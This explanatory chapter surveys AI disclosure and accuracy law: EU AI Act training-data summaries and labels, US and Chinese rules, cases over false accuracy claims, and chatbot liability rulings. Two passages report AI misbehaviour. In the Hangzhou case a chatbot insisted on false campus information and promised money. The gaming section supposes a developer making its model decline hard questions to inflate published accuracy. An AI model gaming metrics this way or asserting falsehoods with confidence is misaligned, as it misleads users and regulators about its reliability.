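The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give regulators technical documentation on request, give companies that build products on their models a shorter set of information, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53 requires developers to include the results of the model's evaluation in their documentation for regulators, but the list of minimum contents, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, requires detailed results only for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. For other models, the list includes the release date, the number of parameters and the energy consumption, but no accuracy measure or training cutoff date. Regulators must also keep what they receive confidential,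 so users would not see an accuracy score even if a developer submitted one.

Companies that build on a model are supposed to gain "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* provides little of that understanding. A company making a travel assistant would learn the longest input the model accepts and where its training data came from. It would not necessarily learn whether the model's knowledge of visa rules ends in 2024 or 2026, and without that information it couldn't tell its customers.

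Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form specifies whether each item is for regulators, companies building on the model, or both. Developers must report the energy used in training to two significant figures and are advised to describe the training process in about 400 words. The form has no field for accuracy, test results or a knowledge cutoff.

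The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* notes that evaluations of systemic-risk models are covered in a separate chapter, Safety and Security. That chapter is about severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer could follow it carefully without measuring how often its model gets facts wrong, such as a person's date of birth.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to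 stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The paper is about safety, but the same problem affects accuracy, as the competing definitions of a hallucination rate show.

### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary is the only item under Article 53 that an ordinary user can read. Developers must publish it on their websites and wherever they distribute the model, by the day the model enters the European market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to describe the kinds of data, their rough size and their main sources. The summary must also give the latest month in which the developer collected training data and state whether training continues on newer data after that.

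In a January 2025 outline, the AI Office (2025) had listed a "knowledge cut off date" instead. The final wording is easier for a developer to answer but less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a claim. It covers every stage of training, including later rounds that may add only a little recent material. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the template would call for a date at least five months after the model's reliable cutoff, and the model's knowledge of some subjects may end before that cutoff.

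Dates in the template also refer to when the developer collected a page, not when someone wrote it, so a ten-year-old article downloaded in June 2026 counts as June 2026 data. The mandatory sections don't cover pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, though whether an answer is current often depends on those pages.

The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission's notice adds that consumers' interests "may also be relevant", but the template has no question about accuracy.

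The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), which makes the open Apertus models, wrote that the "knowledge cutoff" of its pre-training data was 28 April 2026. This date is more precise than the template requires, but it covers only the first stage of training.

Many developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. By March 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had listed 80 summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* and graded 64 of them, using a method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+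 for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+, and the original Apertus summary received an A and an A+. The lab also named 46 models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that seemed to need a summary but had none that it could find.

These grades rate how well a developer describes its data, so a model with an A+ summary may still be wrong more often than one with a D.

A common template hasn't made the summaries easy to compare, either. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, collected the ones he could find in July 2026. They came as PDFs, a text file and an interactive widget, and there was no official registry of them. Nobody outside the companies had audited the answers. The categories for training-data size were also too coarse, with a small model of 3 billion parameters falling into the same top band for text as Gemini 3 Pro. A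 law on accuracy figures could have the same problems if it let developers choose the questions or report only a broad band.

### Labels for AI-made content

Under European law, the disclosure that users see directly is about where a text or conversation comes from. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

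The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that the notice will let people "calibrate their trust in the content". The notice can do this only in a limited sense because it is the same for right and wrong answers, as is the fixed warning below ChatGPT's text box. It might correct someone who thought she was talking to a pharmacist, but a person who deliberately opened ChatGPT learns nothing from it.

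Labels on published articles are a little more informative. Organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as health or politics, unless a qualified person has examined its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. Checking the spelling isn't enough. Where publishers follow the rule, a label suggests that nobody has properly checked the article, which is a reason to be more careful with it. An article without a label may be human work or reviewed AI text, and either can contain errors.

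### Three American rules

California's AB 2013 resembles the European summary. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI that Californians can use have had to post a high-level description of their training data. The law lists twelve items, including the sources of the data, whether the data include personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether collection is continuing. Start and end dates are more useful than an end date alone, but neither shows how far the model's knowledge of a subject extends, and none of the items covers accuracy. The law applies to systems released since 2022 and sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

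The federal government addresses the truthfulness of AI models through its purchasing rules. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, under which agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The memo sets no accuracy threshold and doesn't require disclosure of error rates by subject.

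Its truth-seeking principle does apply to the answers themselves, requiring a model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This requirement is unusual and could help. But without a test of whether the model hedges on the doubtful answers, a vendor could satisfy the wording with a model that hedges on every answer.

The most detailed of the three is HTI-1, a health-software rule from 2024. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified electronic health-record software to provide up to 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These include a tool's purpose, the uses it is unsuitable for, how well it performed in testing, and how often the developer will recheck it. Clinicians can open this information in the software, but patients generally can't.

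These descriptions come close to reporting accuracy by subject, because each covers one tool with one purpose, but they may be too long for a busy doctor to read. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirements, often called the model-card rules, as part of a broad cut to the certification programme.

### China's duty to improve accuracy

Chinese rules address accuracy more directly. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to take effective steps to make its output more accurate and reliable. A 2024 technical document from a national standards committee adds that companies should display the service's limitations where users can easily see them. But neither text requires companies to publish an error rate, and a general statement of limitations could be as uninformative as "ChatGPT can make mistakes."

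### False accuracy claims

A developer that does publish an accuracy figure must be able to support it, because ordinary consumer law forbids deceptive advertising. Two American cases show how this works.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. Under the settlement, if Pieces uses such a figure in its marketing, it must define the metric there and explain how it calculated the figure. It must also warn customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

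The advertised figure would have been extraordinarily hard to establish. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for retesting corrections, somebody trying to support a rate below one in 100,000 would have to check

$$n = \frac{3}{0.00001} = 300{,}000$$

summaries and find no severe error in any of them. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of work. The word "severe" also leaves open how many other errors the summaries contained.

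The second case involved Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, alleged that independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general content. If half of the test texts were AI-written, that is barely better than guessing. According to the FTC, Workado had built the program to classify academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text. Reporting accuracy by subject is meant to prevent developers from generalizing a good result in one domain to all the others.

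The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, email customers about the case and report on its compliance. The order doesn't require Workado to publish accuracy figures. The Texas settlement is more useful to readers because it requires an explanation wherever a figure appears.

Both cases punished specific claims, which gives developers an awkward incentive to be vague. Regulators can test the error rates a company publishes for each subject, but nobody can disprove a general warning that its AI can make mistakes.

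### Whether disclaimers limit liability

Courts have begun to decide how far a warning about a chatbot's limitations protects the company when an answer causes harm. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, by Cai, reviews four recent cases from China, Germany and the United States. In one, a Chinese chatbot gave a student false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the company because a chatbot is not a legal person. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, so the company would be liable only if it was at fault. It found no fault, citing the company's warnings about limitations and its safeguards against hallucination. The student had also shown no actual harm.

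OpenAI's warnings to users were one of several reasons it won *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The court found that the warnings made it less reasonable to read the answer as fact. The journalist had also checked the claim and hadn't believed it, and Walters could not show damage to his reputation. A developer would find it harder to defend a case in which a reader believed such an answer and acted on it.

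A company has less protection when its chatbot describes the company's own terms. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable and called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

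So a link to accurate information didn't excuse the false answer. That seems right, because most people don't open links. The Hangzhou and Georgia courts gave warnings more weight than the experiments justify. The two experiments that tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning found no significant effect on what people believed or did. A court may reasonably count a warning as evidence that a company took some care, but it shouldn't assume that the warning made users careful.

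European law may soon give warnings less weight. A new directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was negligent, and the maker can't use a contract to avoid liability. The directive's preamble says that warnings can't by themselves make a defective product safe. The preamble also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong drug dose from a chatbot is a defect in software or just false information.

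### The case for mandatory accuracy figures

Some economists argue that the law needn't require any of these disclosures, because developers would make them voluntarily. Suppose models vary from 60% to 100% accuracy and users, knowing nothing else, assume each is 80% accurate. The developer of a 95% model gains by publishing its figure. Users should then lower their estimate for the models whose developers haven't published, so the next-best developer publishes too, and this continues until only the developers of the worst models stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of this argument, called unravelling, in 1981.

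Voluntary disclosure depends on users treating silence as bad news, and they often don't. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, participants with low numbers tended to hide them, and other participants guessed too high when estimating the hidden numbers. Chatbot users are likely to be worse at this, since many don't know that anyone measures hallucination rates and wouldn't notice a missing one. A legal requirement to publish these rates would expose the developers that now gain from withholding them. It could also set a single definition, so that users could compare rates measured the same way. The market experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests that even partial figures would help people avoid poor systems.

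Restaurant hygiene grades are the usual example of successful disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest inspection. Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that customers became more responsive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital data in 2019 and traced the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had pushed up admissions before the grades began.

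There is still good evidence that people respond to a grade, but only weak evidence that they become healthier as a result. The restaurant grade cards also had two advantages that the AI rules mostly lack. Customers saw them at the door while deciding whether to eat there, and an inspector chose the grade. In contrast, AI companies fill in the European training-data summary themselves and post it on their own websites.

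### The case against them

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure routinely fails in mortgages, medicine, online contracts and many other areas. They say lawmakers like it because it seems cheap and offends few people, but readers don't have time for all the notices they receive and often lack the knowledge to understand them. They doubt that simpler wording will make disclosure work, because the decisions themselves are complicated. Studies of online behaviour support their view that people seldom read disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

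The objection is strong against long disclosures, such as a list of 31 attributes or a lengthy PDF, but weaker against a short figure next to the answer. A disclosure can also help users indirectly, through the few people who read it. Hardly any users will open 80 training-data summaries, but the Dublin researchers did, and journalists could report the grades they gave. A hospital choosing software could use accuracy tables that its patients would never see. This works only if the disclosure includes information about accuracy, which the training-data summaries don't.

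Gaming is a more serious problem, because a mandate increases the reward for reporting good results. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the 1990s, hospitals and surgeons appear to have avoided sicker patients. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the sicker patients fared worse as a result. A developer could similarly make its model avoid hard questions. In the drug-dose example, having the model decline the 20 doses with a low-confidence label would raise its published accuracy from 64% to 80%, although it would have learned no new doses. A user may well prefer that model, but she should know that it leaves two in five questions unanswered. A law would therefore have to require developers to disclose the share of questions the model answers along with its accuracy on them.

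Grades can be gamed in another way. Ho found in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which made the grade almost useless for choosing between them. If a regulator gave an A to every model above some score, developers and testers would both have reasons to let most models reach it.

Then there is the cost. To estimate an accuracy of 64% to within 3 percentage points, a tester needs about

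$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.64 \times 0.36}{0.03^2} \approx 980$$

questions. For 42 topics, the number in the first version of AA-Omniscience, that comes to about 41,000. Running them is cheap, but experts have to write and check them, replace those that leak or go out of date, and do it all in more than one language. OpenAI or Google could easily pay for this, while a small open-source developer might not. A public body could write one test for everyone and spread the cost, but it would have to keep the questions secret, since every developer would have a reason to train on them.
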